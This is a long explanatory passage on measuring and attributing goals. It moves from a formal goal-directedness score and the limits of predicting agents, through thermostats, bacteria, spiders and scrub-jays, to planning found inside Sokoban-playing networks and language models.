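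The score can't be negative without that correction, because the random policy is always one of the candidates and predicts exactly as well as guessing. The score also has a maximum, because no log-probability can exceed 0. For one decision, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of acts, which is 0.69 for two acts and 1.39 for four. For ten decisions with two acts each, it is 6.93. A perfect mouse in a big maze therefore scores higher than a perfect mouse in a small one. We have more evidence that the first mouse's success is no accident, but it isn't more goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

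A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. If a mouse always turns left when it rains, it still scores 0 for the goal of making it rain. All its policies lead to the same average amount of rain, so the most random policy with that average is the fully random one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing.

### When the goal is unknown

Often an observer suspects that a system cares about something but doesn't know which outcome it prefers. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score across a class of utility functions. If the only question is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions, because the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or not mind.

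The observer still has to decide which variables the utility functions may depend on. If these include the system's own acts, every deterministic policy can get the highest score, by the same construction that made the twitching robot a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a system on the states its acts bring about. They see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces, because that text consists of the model's own acts.

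They tried both versions of the score in a small grid with a cliff along one side, where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. They rewarded the agent for reaching a goal area and found an optimal policy for each size of area. As the area grew from one square to three, the policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose to 18.9 with four squares, although the policy was optimal every time. A bigger target is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best explained the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so assuming it wanted only those squares predicted its path better than using the actual reward. The utility function with the best score may therefore be narrower than the one that produced the behaviour.

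The score also depends on the kind of mistakes the agent makes. In the same grid, an otherwise optimal agent that took a tenth of its steps at random scored 2.4 for its actual reward, against 26.1 for a utility function that the algorithm found. A likely reason is that this agent is as likely to move at random next to the cliff as anywhere else, while the formula assumes that it makes costly mistakes less often. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer can't avoid making this sort of assumption about the planner.

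More importantly, the score covers only situations in which the observer has seen the system act. On ordinary days, the woman and her neighbour both take the bus, which is also the better option by her figures, so both get a perfect score of 0.69. If there is a strike every other day, she still scores 0.69, because she takes the taxi on those days. He takes the bus out of habit, whether or not there is a strike. The best fit for him is a slightly negative β, about −0.07, which gives a score of 0.27. Because he averages 43 on her scale and a coin toss would average 54, the signed version wrongly counts him as weakly trying to be late.

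MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest calculating the score after an experimenter has changed how the environment works, as in Kenton and colleagues' test. That would combine a graded score with the changes that distinguish the woman from her neighbour.

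### Missing cheese, other kinds of cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such score is objective. One of their test cases for this score is a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. Every mouse in this grid scores 0, because none of them can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it is what one would expect from a measure of evidence. Equal scores in this grid don't show that the mice are equally directed towards cheese, and the observer can add some cheese and try again.

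They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If all the mouse's options have the same expected utility, the most random policy is again the fully random one, and the score is 0. They suspect that the result depends on how one draws the diagram, since the mouse's choices lead to different states on the way, but including those states doesn't change the score.

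Their objection about how finely to describe a goal, mentioned in the first section, is harder to answer, but tests can distinguish between some descriptions. Suppose a mouse always prefers cheese to an empty square but chooses at random between an old piece and a new one. In trials with a single piece, it scores 0.69 for getting cheese. In trials with both, it scores 0 for getting the old piece, so it doesn't seem to want that piece in particular. An experimenter could also feed the mouse something else first to see whether it is only hungry.

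But no number of trials can tell every possible goal apart, and it is especially hard to tell means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If the woman's choice of transport affects her chances of getting the job only through her time of arrival, she scores at least as high for arriving at a certain time as for getting the job. The theorem is useful for detecting long-term goals early, because a goal for next year should already show up in what a system does tomorrow. It also means a high score for punctuality doesn't show that she values punctuality for its own sake.

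Rajcic and Søgaard infer from such cases that the score describes only how well a model fits a system. This seems right about "the" goal of a system, since the score always depends on which variables somebody chose. But the score isn't a matter of opinion, because two observers who agree on the variables and the trials will calculate the same number, which could differ from what either expected.

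Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the diagram contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from it no longer works. One mouse might walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other would have to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for this, but the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

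The score still works if there is a second mouse with fixed habits, because the observer can treat that mouse as part of the environment, like the wind in the grid with the cliff. If the second mouse changes its behaviour in response to the first mouse's policy, the observer has to predict its response to every policy the first mouse might have had, and the score doesn't provide a way to do this. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put several agents in a realistic simulation and watch how they behave, without trying to identify their goals. This might reveal dangerous behaviour, but the observer would still need a reason to expect the same behaviour outside the simulation.

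### When the goal is known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants might still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. This is true even if the agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to its world model, the model is right about the effects of every act in the original environment, and the observer has unlimited data from that environment.

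Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get as many good outcomes as possible. In the original group of patients, treatment 0 works for 40 per cent and treatment 1 for 60 per cent, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Two-fifths of these patients have high blood pressure. A doctor then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone high blood pressure. The paper describes two world models that agree completely about the original patients but disagree about the new ones.

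| Patients | World model | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug | First model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug | Second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI keeps using treatment 1 if it has the first model but switches to treatment 0 if it has the second. The models make different predictions about what would happen to patients with low blood pressure if a drug raised it. The original data contain no such patients, so nothing the AI did for the original group could show which model it has.

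Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out an act. She has to compare the worst possible result of one act with the best possible result of the other. Among the original patients, 40 per cent had high blood pressure and did well on treatment 1, and 20 per cent had high blood pressure and did well on treatment 0. The second drug doesn't change anything for these people. The other 60 per cent, with low blood pressure, might all do badly or all do well once the drug raises it:

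treatment 1 works for between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

treatment 0 works for between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90 per cent of the original patients had had high blood pressure, each range would be only 0.1 wide. If the bottom of one range were then more than 0.1 above the bottom of the other, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and the observer could predict the AI's choice. The more a new situation resembles those an agent has already dealt with, the more its past behaviour reveals about what it will do. To predict what the AI will do in a situation it has hardly ever met, the observer would have to test it there or find out which world model it has learned.

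## Do thermostats, bacteria and animals have goals?

We can predict well when a thermostat will turn the heating on by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20 °C, although it has no world model and never compares options. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines of this general kind really do have purposes. They thought the important feature was *negative feedback*, meaning that the machine responds to the gap between its present state and some final state in a way that closes the gap.

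According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device wasn't a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that only some machines have a purpose of their own. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has one, because it keeps correcting its course towards the target. A clock doesn't, because it doesn't move towards any final state, even though people make it for a purpose. A gun doesn't either, because it can hit a target but can just as well fire at random.

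Feedback can also go wrong. Suppose a machine corrects its error by k times the error at each step, so that

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If k is 0.5, an error of 8 centimetres shrinks to 4 and then to 2. If k is 2.5, the machine overshoots by more each time, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that people with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, move in a similar way. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

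Some systems with feedback also make predictions. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. To do this, the cat only has to predict the mouse's path. To choose by expected outcomes, it would also have to work out what would happen if it ran somewhere else.

### What a thermostat lacks

A simple thermostat measures the temperature and compares it with the target on its dial. With the dial at 20 degrees, it turns the heating on below 19.5 and off above 20.5, and leaves it unchanged in between.

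The thermostat most clearly lacks predictions, one of the four parts of choosing by expected outcomes. It doesn't calculate how warm the room will get if the heating stays on. It has two possible acts, but it doesn't consider them as options, and its rule goes straight from a temperature to an act. The preferred temperature set on its dial is something like a criterion, but the thermostat applies it to the room's current temperature, not to possible outcomes. The textbook section *Agents* describes the thermostat as having embedded preferences that it arguably doesn't know about.

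The two criteria that psychologists use for rats separate these parts quite well. If someone turns the dial down to 16, the thermostat turns the heating off at once. Its behaviour depends on the dial's current setting, so it passes something like the desire criterion. But if an electrician connects the same wires to an air conditioner, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on when the room is cold and keeps it on as the room gets colder, so it fails the belief criterion.

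### Seeking something that doesn't exist

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that the 1943 definition of behaviour covers even a motionless object, as long as other things move around it. He and another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, also raised the more serious problem that people can look for things that don't exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give Scheffler's examples of the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. A knight can spend his life searching for the Grail without ever receiving a signal from it that corrects his course.

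This is a good objection to the claim that a purposeful system needs signals from its goal, but even a thermostat works without such signals. If someone sets the dial to 40 in a house that the heating can only warm to 25, the thermostat will keep the heating on all day, although the room never reaches 40. Its signals come from the actual room, and its target is a setting inside the device. A defender of feedback can therefore say that the knight also has a target inside him. But then his goal depends on an inner state that stands for the Grail, which is closer to Fodor's view than to a definition based on behaviour.

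The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a definition of goal-directedness that did not require a system to receive signals from its goal or represent it. He identified two features of goal-directed systems. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistence* means that it gets back on course after a disturbance. His standard example was the water content of human blood. If it rises above or falls below about 90 per cent, the kidneys and muscles adjust how much water they remove or release until it returns to normal.

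Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that this solves the problem. A salmon returning to the stream where it hatched will keep correcting its course even if the stream has dried up. But if it stops at a dry river bed, its movements fit the goal of reaching the river bed as well as they fit the goal of reaching the stream. We could ask where it would have gone if there had been water, though Okasha thinks it is better to look at what happens inside the salmon. The Grail is a harder case, because Nagel required the system to be able to adjust itself so as to reach the goal. Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that this requirement rules out impossible goals.

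Nagel's definition also counts too many things as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any small push, so it is both plastic and persistent. Nagel answered that the forces that disturb a goal-directed system must be independent of those that restore it, except where the system itself links them. His example was a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The machine therefore creates the link between speed and spread, whereas Nagel thought laws of nature alone link the push on a marble to the force that brings it back.

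Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that if you shatter the bowl, the link between pushing the marble and its return disappears too. The bowl therefore satisfies Nagel's condition, just as the governor does. Requiring a more complicated system doesn't help. A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has two independent forces that bring it back to rest, but nobody would say that the magnet gives it a goal. Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

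### How a bacterium finds sugar

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can't steer, but it swims towards sugar by a method not much more complicated than the thermostat's. When its flagella, the long threads that propel it, all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight *run* of about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a largely random direction.

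A bacterium tends to delay its next tumble when the sugar concentration around it has risen. Sugar binds to receptors on the cell, and slower chemical changes in the receptors act as a memory of the concentration a few seconds ago. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time or between the two ends of their bodies. They suddenly mixed bacteria into a solution with more of an attractive chemical, so that the concentration was higher than before but the same everywhere. The cells swam smoothly for a while, as they do when they are swimming up a gradient.

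A small difference in the length of the runs is enough to carry a bacterium up the gradient. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, either straight up or straight down the gradient, and its runs average 1.3 seconds going up and 1 second going down. One run in each direction takes it 26 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 6 micrometres. With two tumbles of 0.1 seconds each, this takes 2.5 seconds, so the cell climbs at an average of 2.4 micrometres per second.

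The cell compares conditions at two moments on the path it is taking. It doesn't predict what it will find if it keeps going, and it doesn't compare that path with alternatives, since it can detect conditions in another direction only by swimming that way. Delaying a tumble works because a direction that has been good for the last second is usually good for the next, but the cell doesn't represent this fact.

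The best candidate for what the cell values is the binding of certain molecules to its receptors. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't digest but that resemble sugars it can. Mutants that had lost the ability to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, whereas a rat presses a lever less often for sucrose pellets after becoming ill from them.

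### Goals from history

If Bedau is right that goals involve value, one has to explain what makes sugar good for a bacterium and a warm room not good for a thermostat. One possible answer is that the bacterium's history makes it so. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright argued that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does, as a heart is. He treated goals in a similar way:

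An agent performs a behavior B for the sake of a goal G if it does B because B tends to bring about G.

Bacteria delay tumbling the way they do because doing so led their ancestors to food. On this account, a bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical is making a mistake, even though its receptors and flagella are working properly.

But it isn't obvious whether the goal is the food or the thing that the receptors detect. Okasha discusses Wright's example of plankton that move up and down during the day. Experimenters can show, by changing the lighting, that the plankton move to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright called this their goal and said the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the movement's function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he agrees that a behaviour can aim at one thing because something that usually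 accompanies it is useful.

The main objection to Wright is that two identical systems can have different histories. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact copy of him. If the lightning assembled a copy of a bacterium instead, the copy would swim up a sugar gradient just as the original does, but none of its parts would be there because of what such parts had done before.

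Defenders of historical accounts usually accept that the copy would have no functions or goals at first. They reply that a theory of real organisms doesn't have to fit our intuitions about impossible coincidences, and that without history we couldn't distinguish a failing heart from one that was never supposed to pump. This is reasonable if we want to know what counts as a malfunction, but it doesn't help us predict what a bacterium will do next, because the copy and the original will do the same thing.

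### Goals from self-maintenance

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that the standards for an agent's behaviour must come from the agent itself. The people in the house set a thermostat's target, and the thermostat is unharmed if the room freezes. A bacterium has to take in sugar to keep rebuilding itself, and it dies if it fails for long enough. They also require an agent to be distinct from its surroundings and to regulate its own exchanges with them. A candle flame sustains itself by drawing in air and melting wax, but it doesn't adjust this process when the wax runs low.

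This account doesn't depend on the past, so the bacterium from the swamp would have goals as soon as it needed food. How a cell's movements relate to its needs also matters on this account. Besides its receptors for particular chemicals, *E. coli* has sensors that respond to changes in its energy supply. Movements guided by these sensors fit the account better than the mutants' attraction to a sugar they can't use.

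One difficulty with this account is that organisms do things that don't help them survive. Pacific salmon swim hundreds of kilometres upstream, spawn and die. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama connect goals more broadly to maintaining an organism's whole organisation of sensing and acting, so that keeping up a way of behaving can matter as well as staying alive. This may explain why someone practises the piano every day, but the salmon's death ends its way of behaving too. One could say that the salmon's lineage maintains itself, rather than the salmon. But then the salmon's goals would depend on how its ancestors reproduced, which is much closer to Wright's account.

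### Goals by degrees

Lee and McShea think the search for a definition may be premature, and they measure persistence and plasticity instead. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how much longer the system's path gets as it starts further from the goal, compared with a system that goes straight there. They apply both measures to *E. coli* and to a person following a heat gradient.

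The bacterium in the example above spends 1.3 of every 2.3 seconds of swimming on the way up, or 57 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance. It swims 46 micrometres for every 6 that it gains, nearly eight times the direct distance. A marble that slides slowly through honey to the bottom of a bowl goes straight there from every starting point, so it would score better on both measures. Lee and McShea mean the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and don't claim that a high score makes something goal-directed. Among those systems, the scores can show which species is more persistent, or why.

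Daniel McShea also has a theory of what these systems have in common, called field theory. A goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure that guides it, such as the sugar gradient around a bacterium or the wall along which someone feels for a light switch. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) emphasises that no intention is necessary. The bowl guides the marble in the same way, so the theory faces Nagel's problem again. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) adds that it only makes sense to say that something is trying if it could fail, as a lion usually does when it chases a gazelle. But marbles can fail too, because a hard enough push will knock one out of its bowl. McShea can accept that a marble is goal-directed to a very small degree, but then he needs a scale on which it scores lower than the bacterium.

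The biologist Michael Levin has suggested a different scale, the size of the largest goal that a system can pursue. A bacterium responds to its immediate surroundings over a few seconds, while a person can work for something that will happen on another continent after her death. Levin also places groups of cells on this scale. If you cut certain flatworms into pieces, each piece normally regrows whatever is missing. Levin's group briefly treated some pieces with a chemical that interferes with electrical communication between cells, and these grew a head at both ends. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had altered their genes.

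Levin concludes that the cells store a target shape and that the treatment rewrote it. This resembles changing the address in the delivery robot's memory and checking whether the robot drives somewhere else. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. A sceptic can answer that a light switch also stays where you leave it, and that the worm may simply have two stable ways of growing. Levin replies that talking about targets helps researchers, who can try to change the target and let the cells work out the details. He can also point to tadpoles whose eyes and other facial organs his group had displaced. The organs moved along unusual paths, and the tadpoles still became mostly normal frogs. This is good evidence for feedback, but it makes the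 tissue look more like a sophisticated thermostat than like the woman choosing how to get to her interview.

Okasha suspects that people group these cases together only because each reminds them of someone trying to do something. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. If the cases do share something important, he thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

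### Selection, control and a growing tree

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski divides the cases another way. A *selection* process tries options, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. Only the final choice matters, and trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can follow only one path, and every turn affects where it can go next.

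A system can use both control and selection. A chess program is a controller in a real game because it can't take its moves back, but it selects each move by examining thousands of possibilities. The woman on her way to the interview can make only one journey, but she first compares three in her head. Choosing a strategy by its expected outcome is therefore control by means of selection. Demski thinks a guided missile probably calculates its course from a formula, so it could have a model of where its target is going without comparing possible courses.

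*Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as an optimizer only if it has selection inside it. Demski finds this too narrow because it excludes plants, which he describes as very complex thermostats. Plants have no apparent stored target but can achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings.

A growing tree is a test of the distinction. It grows only once, and a branch it grows today will shade the ones below it next year, so it seems to be a controller. But many trees also grow more branches than they keep and shed those that get too little light, which looks like trying out options and keeping the good ones. Demski's treatment of gambling machines suggests how to classify the tree. Someone who plays several machines to find out which pays best is also trying out options, but Demski calls this control because the player wins or loses real money on each attempt. A tree likewise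 uses wood to grow every branch, even those it later sheds. The bacterium, which tries directions by swimming in them, is a controller for the same reason. Demski admits that he can't state the distinction precisely, and suggests that it may describe two ways of analysing a system as much as two kinds of system.

In 2020, the AI researcher Alex Flint defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. This definition ignores what happens inside the system. A tree fits it well. Acorns can land at any angle in many kinds of soil and still grow into oaks. If the wind pushes a young tree over, its top bends upwards again, and if a deer eats the top, a side branch often takes over.

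As Babcock and McShea point out, squirrels eat most acorns before they can grow into trees. Flint's definition allows for this, because an optimizing system only has to resist some disturbances. A bigger problem is that the target depends on how long we watch. Over a hundred years, the acorn and its surroundings tend towards an oak tree. Over a thousand years, the oak dies and rots, and the same matter tends towards soil, from an even wider range of starting states. We would say the acorn was growing into an oak, not into soil, but Flint's definition gives no reason to prefer the oak as the target. It also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, which Flint accepts. His definition is useful for finding systems that are hard to push off course, but it doesn't distinguish those that have goals from those that don't.

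### Spiders that take detours

Some animals appear to compare routes before they move. *Portia* spiders, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often take detours to reach their prey. In 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let these spiders look at prey from a raised starting point with two routes leading away, only one of which reached the prey. To reach it, the spiders had to first move away and lose sight of it. They took the correct route more often than the wrong one.

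Okasha describes a simpler explanation, from the psychologist Louise Barrett, for spider behavior that looks like planning. Before setting off, the spider looks back and forth over the scene. Experiments suggest that it uses a rule based on whether there are horizontal lines in its view, and that this rule is enough to lead it along the right path. If so, someone who attributed beliefs and desires to the spider would misunderstand how it finds its way.

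A later experiment makes it unlikely that the spiders only follow what they can see at each moment. In 2016, Fiona Cross and Jackson put spiders of 15 species on top of a tower from which they could see two boxes, one with prey in it. The spiders avoid water, which surrounded the platform below, so they had to climb down and take one of two walkways. They could no longer see the prey after they left the tower, and some had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the correct one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

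The spiders must have remembered something from the top of the tower, but it could have been simple. If the scanning rule left a spider looking at the start of the correct walkway, the spider would only have to remember that place and go there. But following each route with the eyes and rejecting one with a gap is a way of comparing two options. Barrett's explanation counts against the idea that the spider reasons about its route anything like a person does, but it doesn't show that the spider never compares the routes.

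### Jays that store food for later

Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it. In 2007, Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tested whether the birds store what they will want later or what they want now. As in some of the rat experiments, the researchers made one food less attractive by feeding the animals a lot of it first. If a jay eats its fill of nuts and can then hide both nuts and kibble, what it should hide depends on what the experimenters will feed it just before it gets its stores back.

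| Group | Eats before hiding food | Eats before recovering it | Will then prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same food | Nuts | Nuts | Kibble |
| Different food | Nuts | Kibble | Nuts |

On the first trial, both groups mostly hid the food they hadn't just eaten. They couldn't yet know what would happen before they recovered it, so even a perfect planner might have done this. On later trials, the group that got a different food switched to hiding more of the food they had just eaten. These birds seemed to be storing food for a need they didn't have yet.

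However, the birds changed what they hid only after they had recovered food at least once. A jay that finds nuts when it wants them gets a reward for having hidden them, and a learner like the Q-learner in the first section might then become more likely to hide nuts again. The long delay between hiding the nuts and getting the reward makes this kind of learning harder but not impossible.

Caroline Raby and colleagues, including Dickinson and Clayton, avoided this problem in another experiment published in 2007. Jays spent alternate mornings in two rooms, one where they got breakfast and one where they didn't. Until then they got only powdered nuts, which they couldn't hide. One evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them whole nuts and let them hide these in either room. The birds hid more in the room without breakfast. Past rewards for hiding food there can't explain this, because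 the birds had never had the chance to hide any.

The jays might still have associated that room with being hungry, and hunger might make a jay hide food. In a second version, the birds got breakfast in both rooms but a different food in each, and they tended to hide in each room the food that it usually lacked. Hunger doesn't easily explain this. Critics suggested that jays may have an inborn tendency to spread each kind of food over different places, which would produce the same choices without any prediction of what the bird will want at breakfast. To test this, experimenters could make one of the foods unpleasant after the birds have learned about the rooms. A jay that is planning breakfast should then not hide that food, while a jay that only spreads its food around should still hide it where it is missing, at least if it is willing to hide it at all.

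## Do AI systems choose their actions for the outcomes?

It is hard to tell whether a jay is planning its breakfast, because researchers can't see a plan in its brain. They can inspect every number in an AI system, and for some systems this settles the question, because programmers wrote code that compares outcomes. But most current systems, including language models, are neural networks that learned their behaviour in training. Nobody programmed them to compare outcomes, so researchers have to find out whether they learned to do it.

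### Programs with built-in search

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability, which reflects how promising the move looks at first sight. It also estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then plays through possible continuations, using the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. At each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

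Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate from the continuations tried so far beginning with this move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of continuations tried from this position, n is the number that began with this move, and c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the search has tried one move ten times, with an average estimate of 0.5, and another move once, with an estimate of 0.4. The network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and c is 1. The first move scores 0.5 + 0.6 × √11 / 11 = 0.68, and the second scores 0.4 + 0.3 × √11 / 2 = 0.90. The second move scores higher despite its lower estimate because the search has tried it only once, so the search tries it next. When time runs out, AlphaZero normally plays the move it has tried most often.

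MuZero, a later program from DeepMind, searches in much the same way, but it has to learn its own model of what each action leads to because it isn't given the rules. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses MuZero as an example of an agent that plans with an explicit world model.

Even these programs rely partly on stored values. AlphaZero usually can't search to the end of a game, so it stops after some number of moves and uses the network's estimate of the final result. If someone changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, the change would affect the search only in continuations that reached checkmate. Everywhere else, the search would use estimates learned under the old rules, much like someone acting out of habit.

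The table shows where each part of choosing by expected outcomes would be in three designs.

| Part | Program with built-in search | Trained network without built-in search | Language model that reasons in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate strategies | Sequences of moves in the search | Perhaps patterns of activity in the network | Options written out in the text |
| Predicted outcomes | Positions worked out from the rules or a learned model | Perhaps other patterns of activity | Sentences about what each option would lead to |
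| Criterion | Estimates of the final result or of later reward | Perhaps something learned from reward | The instructions, along with anything learned in training |
| Choice | The move tried most often | The act with the strongest output | The answer at the end of the text |

For a program with built-in search, the table describes what its designers made it do, but for the other designs it is only a guide to where to look.

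### A network that learned to plan

Bush and colleagues looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network's design, which Arthur Guez and colleagues published in 2019, has no search and no explicit world model. The network does three rounds of internal computation before each move and learns from reward.

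Networks of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, and they solve more puzzles if they have to wait before their first move. This looks like planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might also work better with more time. Bush and colleagues therefore count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers first guessed that, for each square, the network might represent the direction from which the player will next step onto it, or that the player never will. It might also represent the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square. To check this, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and received the activations for one square, so it couldn't do much puzzle-solving itself. These probes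 predicted the network's later moves far better than probes that received the board instead of the activations.

Bush and colleagues then used the probes to watch plans develop. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles, the network first planned a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When they made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

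A probe can find information that the network never uses, like the address in the delivery robot's disconnected memory. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the network represented that it would never step on the short route and would start along the long one. They tested 200 of these levels and another 200 in which the routes were for a box. An edit counted as successful if the network solved the puzzle by the long route.

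| Edited layer | Player takes the long route | Same, with a random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, with a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the network replaced a bad plan with a better one. Bush and colleagues didn't identify a score for each plan. Their edits also changed the network's planned route, whereas a devaluation experiment changes the value of the outcome. A closer equivalent would be to change which squares the network represents as targets and check whether it makes new plans to push the boxes there.

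The design may also have made planning easier for the network to learn and for researchers to find, because the network's activations are arranged in a grid like the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

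### Choosing the rhyme first

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that will end with it, although it writes one token at a time and could leave the rhyme until the end of the line. In an example from Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, one line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the next line, its features (patterns of activity that stand for particular things) for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active.

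Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features for one rhyme and added those for another. When they did this at the line break, the model ended the next line with a different word. The same change at other points in the text had no effect.

The planned rhyme affects the words that lead up to it, so the model does more than choose each word for how well it follows the previous ones. But choosing by expected outcomes involves more than this. Several candidate rhymes can be active at once without the model working out how good a line each would produce. The result is also just a word in the model's own text, so planning it doesn't require predicting how anything outside the text will respond.

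Other models seem to plan rhymes later in the line. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Alibaba's open model Qwen-3 14B starts the second line of a couplet with little planning. Partway through, features that represent nearing the end of a line become active, and features for the rhyme then stay active until the model writes a rhyming word. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares several language models, reports planning circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

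### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Researchers have to repeat this sort of investigation for each network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead prove a theorem about any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, whatever its internal structure.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a single result, such as reaching a room, or a sequence of results, and it can offer a choice between sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

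P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × highest possible P(success)

where δ is the largest shortfall allowed. Richens and colleagues show how to use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that a given act leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, this error bound is about 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.0065 for goals of depth 10,001. Agents that can achieve longer goals therefore reveal more accurate models, even if they often fail.

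The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a door with a sticky handle that works 75 per cent of the time. An observer tells it to either press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in the next 100 tries, or press a green button and then have it open more than k times. If k is 60, the robot should press green, and if k is 90, it should press red. The observer tries different values of k, and if the robot switches buttons at about 75, the handle works about three-quarters of the time.

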